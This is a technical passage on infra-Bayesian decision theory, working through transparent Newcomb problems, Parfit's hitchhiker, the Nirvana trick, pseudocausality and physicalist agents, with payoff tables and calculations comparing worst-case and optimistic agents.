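An agent that follows π_21 when Omega has predicted π_22 contradicts the prediction 1% of the time, so p is 0.01. Under π_21 the agent usually takes $100 from a full box, while under π_22 it usually takes both boxes and gets $1. The two distributions overlap by 1%, so D is 0.99. Appel's condition then requires Nirvana to be worth at least 99 times the largest payoff, or $9,999. This is slightly more than the $9,802 above because the condition covers every way of assigning payoffs within the same range.

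Appel illustrates the problem with an agent that has died and is judged by the Egyptian god Anubis. Anubis either lets the agent into the afterlife or has the monster Ammit devour it, based on a prediction of what the agent would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife. The agent would lose almost everything if the prediction were wrong, and would almost never get a chance to disprove it. The agent can disregard wrong predictions if they have only a small effect on the verdict, or if it values Nirvana so highly that even a tiny chance of it makes up for being devoured.

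### Why not use an enormous reward?

An infinite Nirvana gives the right answer for every positive ε, but Kosoy and Appel now prefer to set it equal to the maximum reward, partly because the infinite version is mathematically awkward. The full theory uses negative weights in some intermediate steps, and a negative weight on an infinite reward would give minus infinity, so the theory needs special rules to exclude this case. Combining several hypotheses into a prior also requires removing Nirvana from them first and putting it back afterwards. Appel expected these complications to disappear if Nirvana had the maximum ordinary reward.

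A second reason is that a finite Nirvana avoids the abrupt changes at probability zero that Kosoy considers incompatible with learning. The agent's valuation changes gradually with ε. At N = 1,000, for example, it values π_21 at $10.99 when ε is 0.01, at about $2.00 when ε is 0.001, and at $1 when ε is zero.

With the maximum reward, Nirvana can also be an ordinary state of the world that the agent never leaves and that gives the best reward at every step. The problem then has the states, actions and observations that learning algorithms usually assume. Appel thinks this gives researchers a better chance of finding a practical algorithm.

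Finally, a large Nirvana affects choices that have nothing to do with Omega. Raising N makes the agent more attracted to acts that are very unlikely under its hypotheses. According to Appel, a larger Nirvana lets the agent handle more problems with predictors, but also makes it more eager to defy predictions about itself and less concerned with ordinary payoffs.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker poses the same difficulty as the full-box version. A driver rescues a passenger from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her in the city. If she wrongly predicts that he will refuse, he will probably die without being able to show that she was mistaken.

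Appel worked through a version in which the driver is right 99% of the time. Dying has a utility of 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. At that accuracy, a passenger who would pay has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and one who would refuse has an expected utility of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The worst-case passenger considers two environments, one for each prediction. If the driver predicts refusal, she still rescues the passenger 1% of the time, and a passenger who then pays goes to Nirvana.

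| Policy | Driver predicts payment | Driver predicts refusal | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The passenger gets the same figures by updating on having arrived in the city. This rules out the cases in which the passenger dies, but those have a utility of zero, so they add nothing to the offset.

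With N = 100, the passenger values both policies correctly and pays. With N = 1, the passenger still pays, but values paying at 0.01 instead of 0.396. Appel takes this as a sign that the agent is not reasoning properly and expects that small changes to the problem could make it choose wrongly.

Suppose the passenger could set off on foot instead of waiting for the driver, with a 5% chance of surviving and keeping the money. Walking has an expected utility of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With N = 1, the agent would walk, although waiting and paying has almost 16 times the expected utility.

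The thresholds follow the same pattern as in the problem with the boxes. The largest ordinary payoff is now 0.5, and if N were also 0.5, paying and refusing would tie at 0.005. Appel's smaller value of N is twice that payoff, so the agent still chooses correctly. For the agent to value paying correctly, N must be at least 39.6.

### Playing many times

Repetition can break the tie even if Nirvana is worth no more than the best ordinary outcome. Gelb showed this for a noisy full-box problem with the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000. In her model, contradictions make probability vanish, and the agent minimizes its highest expected loss. The loss is 0 for getting $1,001,000 and 1 for getting nothing, with two values in between:

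- α = 1,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.001, for getting $1,000,000
- β = 1,000,000/1,001,000 ≈ 0.999, for getting $1,000

Gelb's Omega errs only in the agent's favor. If it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B full, it still fills the box with probability ε. If it predicts one-boxing, it always fills the box. An agent with π_21 therefore has a real loss of α, and an agent with π_22 has a real loss of (1 − ε)β. The best choice is π_21 as long as ε is below 0.999. This limit is much higher than before because this Omega never leaves the box empty for a one-boxer.

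In a single episode, the worst-case agent is indifferent between π_21 and π_22 because both have a highest expected loss of (1 − ε)β, which is 0.989 at ε = 0.01. If Omega predicts π_22, box B is empty with probability 1 − ε, and an agent with either policy takes both boxes and has a loss of β. If the box is full, an agent with π_22 gets $1,001,000 and has zero loss. An agent with π_21 contradicts the prediction, so the probability of this case vanishes and also contributes zero loss.

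The tie breaks in the second episode. Suppose the agent's total loss is its average loss per episode, and Murphy has Omega predict π_22 both times. An agent with π_21 avoids a contradiction only if it finds an empty box twice, which has probability (1 − ε)². Its loss in that case is β in each episode, so its expected average loss is:

(1 − ε)²β ≈ 0.979

An agent with π_22 never contradicts this prediction. In each episode it loses β with probability 1 − ε and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is still (1 − ε)β, or 0.989. A box filled by mistake removes this agent's loss in one episode, but for an agent with π_21 it leads to a contradiction, which removes the losses in both episodes.

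We can extend the calculation to n episodes. Suppose the agent always follows π_21, and Murphy makes the false prediction in k of them. Each false prediction leaves a fraction 1 − ε of the probability, so (1 − ε)^k remains at the end. In every history that remains, the agent has found box B empty k times, with a loss of β each time, and full n − k times, with a loss of α each time. The order makes no difference. Murphy chooses k to make the expected average loss as high as possible:

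W_n(π_21) = max_k (1 − ε)^k × [kβ + (n − k)α]/n

Here k can be any whole number from 0 to n. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01.

| Episodes | False predictions | Highest average loss, π_21 | Highest average loss, π_22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
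| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

The loss for π_22 never falls, because Murphy only has to let Omega predict it correctly. For π_21, Murphy loses probability with each false prediction, as he did in the mugging with the biased coin. After about a hundred false predictions, he would lose more than he gained by continuing, so he stops even if thousands of episodes remain. As the number of episodes grows, those hundred affect the average less.

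The agent chooses correctly from the second episode onwards, but it takes much longer to value its policy correctly. Murphy avoids all false predictions only when there are at least 98,901 episodes. With fewer, the agent overestimates the loss from π_21 and might turn down the game for something worse.

The loss falls more slowly when Omega is more reliable. At ε = 0.001, the highest average loss for π_21 is 0.367 over 1,000 episodes and 0.037 over 10,000. If ε is zero, the loss stays at β however long the agent plays.

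These figures also depend on whether a contradiction erases the losses the agent has already suffered. In Gelb's model it does, along with the rest of the history. If Nirvana instead gave the best reward only from the moment of the contradiction onwards, earlier losses would still count. By our calculation, the highest average loss for π_21 over 1,000 episodes would be about 0.099 instead of 0.037.

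The delay matters more for an agent that discounts the future. If it can expose a wrong prediction only in the distant future, a reward that starts then is worth very little to it now. Appel lists this as a problem for further work, because wrong predictions might keep moving later as the agent becomes more patient.

### An agent that sometimes explores

Noise can also come from the agent. Learning algorithms often explore, meaning that they occasionally try a random action to find out what it does. An agent that could choose to randomise would break the Nirvana trick, so Appel has the agent intend a deterministic policy, while a coin outside its control occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it intends.

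Omega's hard-coded prediction is now about what the agent intends to do. In a normal round, Omega fills box B according to the usual rule. In an exploration round, Omega knows that the agent will do the opposite of what it intends, so Omega reverses the rule. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention on seeing the box differs from the one Omega predicted.

Suppose the agent intends to follow π_21, but Omega has predicted π_22. In a normal round, Omega leaves box B empty, the agent takes both boxes, and nothing exposes the mistake. In an exploration round, Omega expects the agent to intend to take both boxes but end up taking one, so it fills box B. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. The coin makes it reach for both, but its intention has already contradicted the prediction, so the agent goes to Nirvana.

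Every wrong prediction now has some chance of exposure, so an agent with an infinite Nirvana values each intention correctly. If it explores 1% of the time, we can calculate what the four intentions earn:

| Intention | Normal round | Exploration round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | B full, takes B only, $100 | B empty, takes both, $1 | $99.01 |
| π_12 | B empty, takes B only, $0 | B full, takes B only, $100 | $1.00 |
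| π_21 | B full, takes B only, $100 | B empty, takes B only, $0 | $99.00 |
| π_22 | B empty, takes both, $1 | B full, takes B only, $100 | $1.99 |

The agent intends to take only box B when it is full, as it should. But the best intention is π_11, which also takes only box B when it is empty, instead of π_21, which then takes both boxes. If Omega predicts correctly, an agent with either intention sees an empty box only when it is exploring, and it then does the opposite of what it intends. It therefore gets the dollar in box A only if it intends to leave it behind.

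Exploration removes the tie only if Omega can foresee the agent's random departures from its policy as well as the policy itself, so it must know how the coin will land before it fills the box. Suppose Omega knew only the agent's intention. If it wrongly predicted π_22, it would leave box B empty in every round, including the exploration rounds. The agent would sometimes take an unintended action, but it would only ever see an empty box, so it would never show what it would have intended on seeing a full one.

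## Can the agent succeed against a perfect predictor without added noise?

A worst-case agent can value π_21 at $100 even if Omega never errs. It can do so by listing the outcomes of each policy separately, by treating some probability-zero events as possible, or by reasoning about the output of its own program. Each method has a drawback, either in what learning algorithms can represent or in what the agent can value.

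### A separate list for each policy

The hard-coded environments let Murphy pair any policy with any prediction. The simplest fix is for the agent to list, for each policy, only what happens if Omega predicts that policy correctly.

| Policy | Outcomes on its list | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| π_11 | B full, takes B only | $100 |
| π_12 | B empty, takes B only | $0 |
| π_21 | B full, takes B only | $100 |
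| π_22 | B empty, takes both | $1 |

Each list has one entry, so Murphy has nothing to choose, and the agent values every policy at what that policy earns. Kosoy and Appel call such beliefs acausal because what the agent sees can depend on its whole policy, including actions it never takes.

The agent's choice no longer depends on hypotheses with very little weight. Suppose it again gives 1% of its prior weight to the hypothesis that somebody always fills box B. It now values π_21 at $100 and π_22 at 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.00.

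Appel proved that this method works for any single problem in which the world depends on the agent's policy, as long as changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. The agent then makes exactly the updateless choice. If it is unsure which of several such problems it faces, it picks the policy whose lowest earnings across them are highest. For example, suppose it knows that Omega is perfect but not whether Omega follows the full-box rule or the empty-box rule. Murphy can then choose only between those two rules. π_12 earns $0 at worst, and π_21 and π_22 earn $1 at worst, but π_11 earns $100 under both rules, so the agent chooses π_11.

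The agent also keeps to its choice when it sees the money. Suppose it planned to take both boxes if box B was empty, and it now sees $100 there. Taking only box B would complete the policy π_21, whose listed outcome has a full box, so this act is worth $100. Taking both boxes would complete π_22, whose only outcome has an empty box. The observation rules out that outcome, which leaves no weight and an offset of $1. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1, so the agent takes only box B.

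This is a strange way to evaluate two-boxing, since the agent uses a history in which the money it sees is missing. But the calculation is well defined, unlike the evidential calculation. The infra-Bayesian update rescales the values of both acts by the same number, which is positive here because π_21 leads to a full box.

### Why no set of environments gives these lists

These lists violate Appel's stricter form of pseudocausality, so no set of ordinary environments can produce them. Any environment that shows an agent with π_22 an empty box and pays it $1 would do the same for an agent with π_21, but the list for π_21 doesn't include $1.

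This is a problem for anyone who wants to build the agent, because learning algorithms usually work with step-by-step models, in which each act moves the model to a new state and produces an observation. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* uses a model of this kind, in which the state records the policy Omega predicted and what the agent has seen so far. Because the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the starting state, Murphy can choose one that records π_22 when the agent follows π_21, which brings back the original failure.

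Appel later identified what such a model lacks. Write each outcome in the table as a complete history, and label it with the policy it belongs to. An agent that is considering π_21 can then narrow down the four histories in two ways:

- It can keep only the history with the label π_21. The worst case is then $100.
- It can ignore the labels and keep every history in which the agent acts as π_21 prescribes. This includes the history in which box B is empty and the agent takes both, so the worst case is $1.

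Either way, the agent counts the histories it rules out as the best possible result. Keeping the labels gives acausal beliefs, and ignoring them gives the same worst cases as the hard-coded environments. The agent fails in the full-box version because it can rule out only histories that conflict with its acts, not those that belong to a different policy with the same acts.

A step-by-step model that includes the labels needs an extra operation before the first step to select the starting state according to the agent's policy. Ordinary learning algorithms have no such operation because in their models an agent affects the world only by acting.

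The agent must also compare many complete policies. In one round it must plan for two situations, which gives four policies. If its choice in a second round can depend on what it saw in both, there are six situations and 64 policies. With a third round, there are 14 situations and 16,384 policies. A short rule might generate all these policies, but the agent must still know what it would do in situations it will never face. Appel treats this as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

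### Why shrinking the noise to zero fails

Another approach keeps the environments unchanged and treats a perfect Omega as the limit of Omegas whose error rate ε approaches zero. With an infinite Nirvana reward, the agent values π_21 correctly for every positive ε, but not when ε is zero.

The problem is e_22, where the expected utility of π_21 is infinite for every ε > 0 but only 1 in the limiting case ε = 0, which Murphy can choose.

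Appel found that the result depends on when we take the limit. Suppose that before taking it, we turn each noisy problem into lists for the four policies and delete every outcome with a chance of Nirvana. In the list for π_21, box B is then full with probability 1 − ε, in which case the agent takes only that box, and otherwise the agent takes both. As ε goes to zero, this becomes a certain $100. The outcome worth $1 never appears because it has a chance of Nirvana for every positive ε, so we have already deleted it.

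Murphy should therefore be able to choose the limit of a sequence of outcomes that have no chance of Nirvana, but not a Nirvana-free limit of outcomes that each have some chance of Nirvana.

### Infinitesimal chances of Nirvana

Appel enforced this restriction with objects called surmeasures. A surmeasure gives each history a weight, as an ordinary measure does, and also marks each history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A Nirvana history with positive weight must be marked possible. One with zero weight may also be marked possible, and its probability is then written 0+, meaning infinitesimal. An infinitesimal chance of an infinite reward still has infinite value, so Murphy avoids it.

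The limit of the noisy versions of e_22 now keeps the noise as a 0+ chance that box B is full. An agent with π_21 finds the box empty with probability 1 and takes both boxes for $1. If it finds the box full, it takes only that box and reaches Nirvana, so its expected utility is infinite, as it was for every positive ε.

The same change removes the other three cells in which Omega was wrong but the agent could not expose the mistake. Every wrong prediction now has at least a 0+ chance of exposure, so the only finite values left are on the diagonal of the table. The agent values π_11 and π_21 at $100, π_12 at $0 and π_22 at $1. An agent with π_22 has no chance of Nirvana in e_22, because it would take both boxes if it saw a full one, just as Omega predicted.

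To make this consistent, Appel changed the distance between two measures, which determines what counts as a limit. If d is the usual distance between the measures m_1 and m_2, and b_1 and b_2 are their offsets, the new distance is:

d_s = max(d(m_1, m_2) + |b_1 − b_2|, γ^t)

Here γ is a number below 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that one surmeasure marks as possible and the other as impossible. If there is no such history, the second term is zero. If γ is 0.9 and t is 2, a noisy environment stays at least 0.81 away from one that rules Nirvana out, however small the noise becomes, so the sequence can no longer converge to the environment that caused the failure.

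### Moving between lists and environments

Appel proved that surmeasures and separate lists are two ways of expressing the same beliefs. The proof starts with any acausal belief that meets the theory's basic conditions. It adds Nirvana wherever the agent acts in a situation that a predicted plan left open, and marks Nirvana as possible even if the situation has probability zero. A set of environments with infinitesimal chances can produce the resulting belief. Deleting every outcome with a possible Nirvana then returns the original lists exactly.

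In the full-box version, consider the incomplete plan "take both boxes if B is empty", which leaves open what to do if B is full. One outcome compatible with this plan is that B is empty and the agent gets $1. Now extend the plan to π_21, under which the agent takes only box B if it is full. We add a probability-zero branch in which the agent sees B full, takes only B and reaches Nirvana. The $1 outcome counts against π_21 if we ignore this branch, but Murphy avoids that outcome if we mark the branch as possible.

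With ordinary probabilities, this translation works in both directions only for beliefs that meet Appel's stricter pseudocausality condition. Infinitesimals extend it to all acausal beliefs. Since Murphy uses only outcomes without Nirvana, both forms of a belief assign every policy the same value. Appel left the choice to taste. Someone who finds Nirvana artificial can use the lists, and someone who wants to describe the world as a set of environments can use infinitesimals.

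However, infinitesimals help only if Nirvana is infinite. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing to an expected value, so π_21 would be worth $1 again. Kosoy and Appel now prefer a finite Nirvana, so they can't use this repair.

### Appel's revised translation

Appel later called the original treatment somewhat embarrassing because of its many technical conditions and hacks, and rebuilt it without infinitesimals. In the version with utilities between 0 and 1, a contradiction has utility 1. Removing the policy labels turns acausal beliefs into ones that a step-by-step model can produce, but it also allows Omega to mispredict. That can lower the value of some policies, so Appel looked for conditions under which their value stays the same.

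The answer is a family of weaker conditions called x-pseudocausality, where 0 < x ≤ 1. The condition requires that, for any policies π and π′ and any utility function that never exceeds x, following π′ when Omega has predicted π is worth at least as much as following π′ when Omega has predicted π′. At x = 1, this is the revised form of full pseudocausality. The condition is easier to satisfy for smaller x, because a contradiction is then worth more relative to ordinary payoffs. If the beliefs meet the condition and no payoff exceeds x, removing the labels leaves every policy's value unchanged.

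For beliefs made up of sets of probability distributions, this is the trade-off p ≥ xD that we applied to a noisy Omega. The weaker conditions don't help when Omega is perfect. If Omega mistakes π_21 for π_22, the agent's chance p of contradicting the prediction is 0, and the distance D is 1 because a correct prediction leads to a full box and the mistaken one to an empty box. The condition then becomes 0 ≥ x, which is false for every permitted x. Removing the labels lowers the value of π_21 from $100 to $1 however small the ordinary payoffs are.

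### An agent that looks for its own program

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) drops the division between an agent and its environment. Each hypothesis describes the physical world together with the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about those outputs. It knows its own source code, so it can ask where a hypothetical universe runs that code and on which inputs. If the hypothesis is true, the agent expects to see those inputs.

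In a second AXRP interview with Daniel Filan (2022), Kosoy explained how to tell whether a universe runs a program. We ask whether the physical world would look different if the program gave different outputs. If it would look completely different, the universe runs the program, but if it would look the same, we cannot say that it does. In an intermediate case, a lamp might be lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions differ by 0.6, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6.

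In the full-box version, Omega fills the box if the agent's program outputs "take B only" on the input "box B is full", and leaves it empty if the program outputs "take both". The two outputs lead to different physical worlds, so by this test the universe runs the program on that input even if nobody ever sees a full box. It makes no difference whether the program runs in front of the boxes or as part of Omega's forecast, because the theory doesn't count copies, as Kosoy told Filan.

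To evaluate π_21, the agent supposes that its program gives the outputs this policy prescribes. The hypothesis links those outputs to the contents of box B, so the box must be full. Murphy cannot choose a world in which the program would take only box B if it were full but Omega has left it empty, because that contradicts the hypothesis whether or not the agent ever sees a full box.

Kosoy originally wrote that these agents, too, could handle only pseudocausal problems, but her spouse, Marcus, pointed out that this was wrong. She then wrote that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem, although she gave no detailed calculation. She also described two problems in which the agent might still not choose as a fully updateless agent would.

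### Two buttons and a green light

In the first problem, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing A and also after pressing B. The agent may not randomize. An updateless agent plans to one-box after either button and earns $100.

A physicalist agent might two-box instead. If it intends to press A, it regards a version of itself that pressed B as not really itself, and so as unpredictable. This follows from a rule about which memories count as real. When the agent considers a policy, it assumes that its program follows the policy only on real memories. For a memory to be real, the universe must run the agent's program at each earlier choice in it, and the program must output the act that the agent remembers. (The agent's computer must also be working correctly.)

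An agent whose program presses A can't have a real memory of pressing B, so Murphy can choose what it would do after B. He chooses two-boxing, and Omega leaves the box empty. With our payoffs, the agent then gets $0 if it one-boxes after pressing A and $1 if it two-boxes, so it two-boxes.

In the second problem, the agent sees a green or red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. But the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green and two-box after red, so Omega fills the box. The agent then sees red and takes both boxes for $101.

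A physicalist agent might two-box after either color. Kosoy explains that if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that all its assumptions about the world needed revising. The definition of a real memory also shows why the buttons matter. Omega's decision doesn't depend on which button the agent would press after green, so the world would look the same either way, and by the test above, we cannot say that the universe runs the program at that choice. A memory of seeing green and then pressing A is therefore not real, and the policy doesn't determine what the agent does next. The ordinary full-box version has no such choice between seeing the box and responding to it.

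Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler rule that requires the program to follow the policy on every input. This rule would give the updateless answer in both problems, but they rejected it because it makes the agent responsible for copies with false memories, and learning requires an agent to trust its memory. They described their own rule as tentative.

### What a physicalist agent can value

Physicalism also restricts the agent's preferences. Under what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations in the universe can never increase the agent's loss. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. It must consider a universe with both experiences at least as good as a universe with only one, and a universe with one at least as good as a universe with neither. The agent can't prefer that an experience never occur,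 however bad it is. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse.

Humans seem to have preferences that break this rule, since people can imagine worlds they think would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that part of the theory is wrong, or that we should accept the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

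## Are impossible worlds or untested counterfactuals to blame?

Impossible worlds and untested counterfactuals, the two explanations people give for the failure, are both partly to blame, but neither is enough alone. The worst-case agent undervalues a policy exactly when it considers a world that could not exist, nothing it does there would reveal Omega's mistake, and it earns less there than it really would.

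### Two explanations

One explanation is that impossible worlds cause the failure. The agent values π_21 at $1 because of environment e_22, which an agent with π_21 can never be in. The Nirvana trick was supposed to leave Murphy only the four finite entries on the diagonal of the table, but it left him eight finite entries.

The other explanation is that a counterfactual goes untested. Nirvana depends on comparing what Omega predicted with what the agent does, but the agent acts only in situations it reaches, so its answer to "what would I do if box B were full?" is tested only if box B is full. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, Appel attributes the failure to problems where the agent has zero probability of reaching a situation in which it could prove a false prediction wrong, so that "false predictions lock you out". In e_22, an agent with π_21 finds the box empty and therefore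 can't show that Omega is wrong about its policy.

When the agent evaluates π_21, it takes for granted that it would take only box B if B were full, but it can't take for granted that Omega has predicted this.

Untested counterfactuals can explain the failure only if the agent is already considering an impossible world. In reality, an agent with π_21 sees a full box every time and takes only that box, so it always passes the test. It misses the test only in e_12 and e_22, where box B is empty, and both are imaginary for this agent. In e_12 it reaches Nirvana anyway, because it takes both boxes when Omega predicted that it would take one, so only e_22 does harm. An agent with π_22 never sees a full box in reality, so it never takes the test, yet the worst-case agent values π_22 correctly at $1.

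### Crossing out the impossible worlds

If impossible worlds cause the failure, removing them should fix it. Suppose we cross out by hand all 12 entries in the full-box table where the policy and the prediction differ. The agent then values the four policies at $100, $0, $100 and $1, which is what they earn, so it picks π_11 or π_21 and no longer fails.

We only need to cross out two of the 12, the $0 for π_11 in e_12 and the $1 for π_21 in e_22. Of the other ten, eight already lead to Nirvana and two pay the same $100 as a correct prediction.

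This result supports the impossible-worlds explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. If untested counterfactuals cause the failure, giving the agent a chance to take the test should also cure it, and an Omega that sometimes fills box B by mistake does this. However, Omega's mistakes also change what the policies earn. A different modification, which comes from an attempt to clarify the question in the transparent problem, leaves the earnings unchanged.

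### Letting a simulation count

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* starts from an inconsistency. An agent that would take both boxes cannot see money in box B if Omega is perfect and puts money there only for agents it expects to take box B alone on seeing it. Taken literally, "you see a full box" therefore leaves only one possible choice, so there is nothing to decide. To compare two choices, we have to drop or weaken one of these assumptions.

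The piece revises an earlier proposal, which was to erase the observation so that the agent forgets having seen a full box. The revised proposal instead weakens the assumption, so that the agent either sees a full box or is the subject of a simulation in which it sees one. An agent that would take both boxes can satisfy this, because Omega can simulate showing it a full box and then leave the real one empty. A reader made the same point with a short computer program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome.

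We can use this to test the worst-case agent (the calculation is our own). Suppose Omega also puts the agent through a drill with play money, whatever it predicts. Box B is full in the drill, and the agent cannot tell the drill from the real choice. If the agent's act in the drill contradicts the prediction, the agent goes to Nirvana as usual.

| Policy | e_11 (B full) | e_12 (B empty) | e_21 (B full) | e_22 (B empty) | Worst case |
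|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $100 | ∞ | $100 | ∞ | $100 |
| π_12 | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | ∞ | $0 |
| π_21 | $100 | ∞ | $100 | ∞ | $100 |
| π_22 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

The agent now values every policy correctly. We did not remove any environment, and the drill pays nothing, so each policy earns what it did before. Only the two entries that we had to cross out by hand have changed. In e_22, for example, an agent with π_21 still finds the real box B empty, but it has shown in the drill that it would take only box B if that box were full.

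Both repairs work by removing the same two numbers, so we can't tell from either one's success which explanation is right.

The drill may not fairly describe the original problem. The erasure piece says that choosing which assumption to weaken is a matter of social convention, not mathematics. It also warns against assuming that a simulation of an agent is that agent, since Omega may need to copy only the part of the mind that makes the decision. A physicalist agent avoids this difficulty because it considers only whether the universe runs its program on the input "box B is full". The agent with hard-coded environments, by contrast, counts only what it does in front of the boxes.

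### Impossible worlds that do no harm

Impossible worlds are not enough to cause the failure. The table for the empty-box version also contains four finite entries where the prediction differs from the policy, but the worst-case agent still chooses π_12 and earns $101.

The same four entries also count against the other explanation. In each, Omega is wrong about what the agent would do with a box it doesn't see, and the agent can't correct the mistake. If an untested counterfactual were enough to cause the failure, the agent would fail here too. It doesn't, because none of these mistakes lowers its payoff.

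Functional decision theory gives another reason not to blame impossibility alone. An agent that follows it also imagines an impossible output of its own decision function, but it one-boxes when it sees a full box because the prediction it imagines changes with its choice. The worst-case agent goes wrong because it imagines worlds where the prediction doesn't match its policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, and this is one case where the approximation fails.

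### An optimist makes the opposite mistake

The harm depends on payoffs, so pessimism may be the real cause. We can test this with an optimist, which judges each policy by its best case and counts a contradiction as minus infinity. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's announcement of infra-Bayesianism suggested this reversal, and it makes no difference in the opaque problem. The calculations for the transparent versions are our own.

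In the full-box version, the optimist has no trouble:

| Policy | e_11 (B full) | e_12 (B empty) | e_21 (B full) | e_22 (B empty) | Best case | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $100 | $0 | $100 | −∞ | $100 | $100 |
| π_12 | −∞ | $0 | −∞ | −∞ | $0 | $0 |
| π_21 | $100 | −∞ | $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| π_22 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The $1 for π_21 in e_22 is still there, but the optimist ignores it because the same row contains $100. It values all four policies correctly and chooses π_11 or π_21, which both earn $100.

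In the empty-box version, the optimist fails:

| Policy | e_11 (B full) | e_12 (B full) | e_21 (B empty) | e_22 (B empty) | Best case | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $100 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | $100 | $100 |
| π_12 | −∞ | $101 | −∞ | −∞ | $101 | $101 |
| π_21 | $100 | −∞ | $1 | $1 | $100 | $1 |
| π_22 | −∞ | $101 | $1 | $1 | $101 | $1 |

The optimist values both π_12 and π_22 at $101, although π_22 earns only $1. It hopes that Omega has mistaken π_22 for π_12. Omega would then fill the box, believing the agent would leave box A behind if it saw the box empty. The agent would find the box full, take both boxes, and never have to show what it would have done if the box had been empty.

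This mirrors the worst-case agent's mistake in the full-box version. If the optimist chose between its two favorites at random, it would earn (101 + 1)/2 = $51 on average. It also ranks π_22, which earns $1, above π_11, which earns $100. A hypothesis with very little weight can again decide the outcome. Suppose the optimist gives 1% of its prior weight to the hypothesis that somebody always leaves box B empty. It then values π_12 at 0.99 × 101 = $99.99 and π_22 at 0.99 × 101 + 0.01 × 1 = $100.00, so it chooses π_22 because of a one-cent difference.

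So pessimism determines which version the agent fails, but it doesn't make failure possible. The worst-case agent can fail when a worse policy can be mistaken for the best one, and the optimist can fail when the best policy can be mistaken for a worse one. Both agents rule out a prediction only if they would act against it in a situation they reach.

Each mistake is worse than the other in one respect. When contradictions are infinitely good or infinitely bad, every finite entry equals what the predicted policy actually earns, so no finite entry exceeds what the best policy earns. An optimist with a single hypothesis can therefore rate a bad policy as equal to the best one, but never higher. A worst-case agent can rate a bad policy higher, as it did when it walked away with $5 instead of staying to earn $100. But the worst-case agent always gets at least as much as it expected, while an optimist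 with π_22 expects $101 and gets $1.

### A case that defeats both attitudes

The two agents fail in different versions of the problem, so one might try to combine them in an agent that ignores contradictions and values each policy at the average of its worst and best remaining payoffs.

| Policy | Full-box: value | Full-box: earns | Empty-box: value | Empty-box: earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $50.00 | $100 | $100.00 | $100 |
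| π_12 | $0.00 | $0 | $101.00 | $101 |
| π_21 | $50.50 | $100 | $50.50 | $1 |
| π_22 | $1.00 | $1 | $51.00 | $1 |

This agent picks the best policy in both versions, and so would an agent using any other weighting that gives some weight to both the worst and best cases. But the agent still misjudges how much playing is worth. It would accept $60 to skip the full-box version, because it values playing at only $50.50.

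Any mixture fails on a simpler problem, even without an option to walk away. The problem is counterfactual mugging with a coin that always lands tails. The predictor never asks for the $100, but it pays $10,000 only to agents that would have handed over the $100 if asked.

| Policy | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
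| Refuse on heads | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

The two policies differ only on heads, which never comes up, so neither can contradict a prediction, and both earn the same payoff in each environment. A pessimist values both at $0, an optimist values both at $10,000, and any mixture of pessimism and optimism also values them equally. No rule that uses only these payoffs can rank one policy above the other.

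To choose correctly, the agent must know which entry in each row belongs to a correct prediction. If we cross out the others by hand, paying yields $10,000 and refusing yields $0. Nirvana can't provide this information because it marks an entry as wrong only when the agent does something that conflicts with it.

### What the failure requires

We can now state the cause more exactly. With an infinite Nirvana reward, the worst-case agent undervalues a policy π if and only if there is another policy π′ that meets two conditions:

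- When Omega has predicted π′, an agent with π does what Omega predicted in every situation it might reach.
- π′ earns less than π when Omega predicts each of them correctly.

The first condition combines the two explanations. A world where Omega has predicted π′ is impossible for an agent with π, and nothing the agent does there reveals that it is impossible. The second condition concerns only payoffs and is not part of either explanation. Both conditions are also components of pseudocausality.

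The following cases each come from one of the worst-case agent's tables for the two transparent versions. All of them involve a wrong prediction.

| Imagined case | Agent contradicts Omega? | Payoff compared with reality | Effect on the policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box, π_21 in e_12 | yes | (Nirvana) | none |
| Full-box, π_21 in e_11 | no | same | none |
| Full-box, π_21 in e_22 | no | $99 less | falls from $100 to $1 |
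| Empty-box, π_22 in e_12 | no | $100 more | none |

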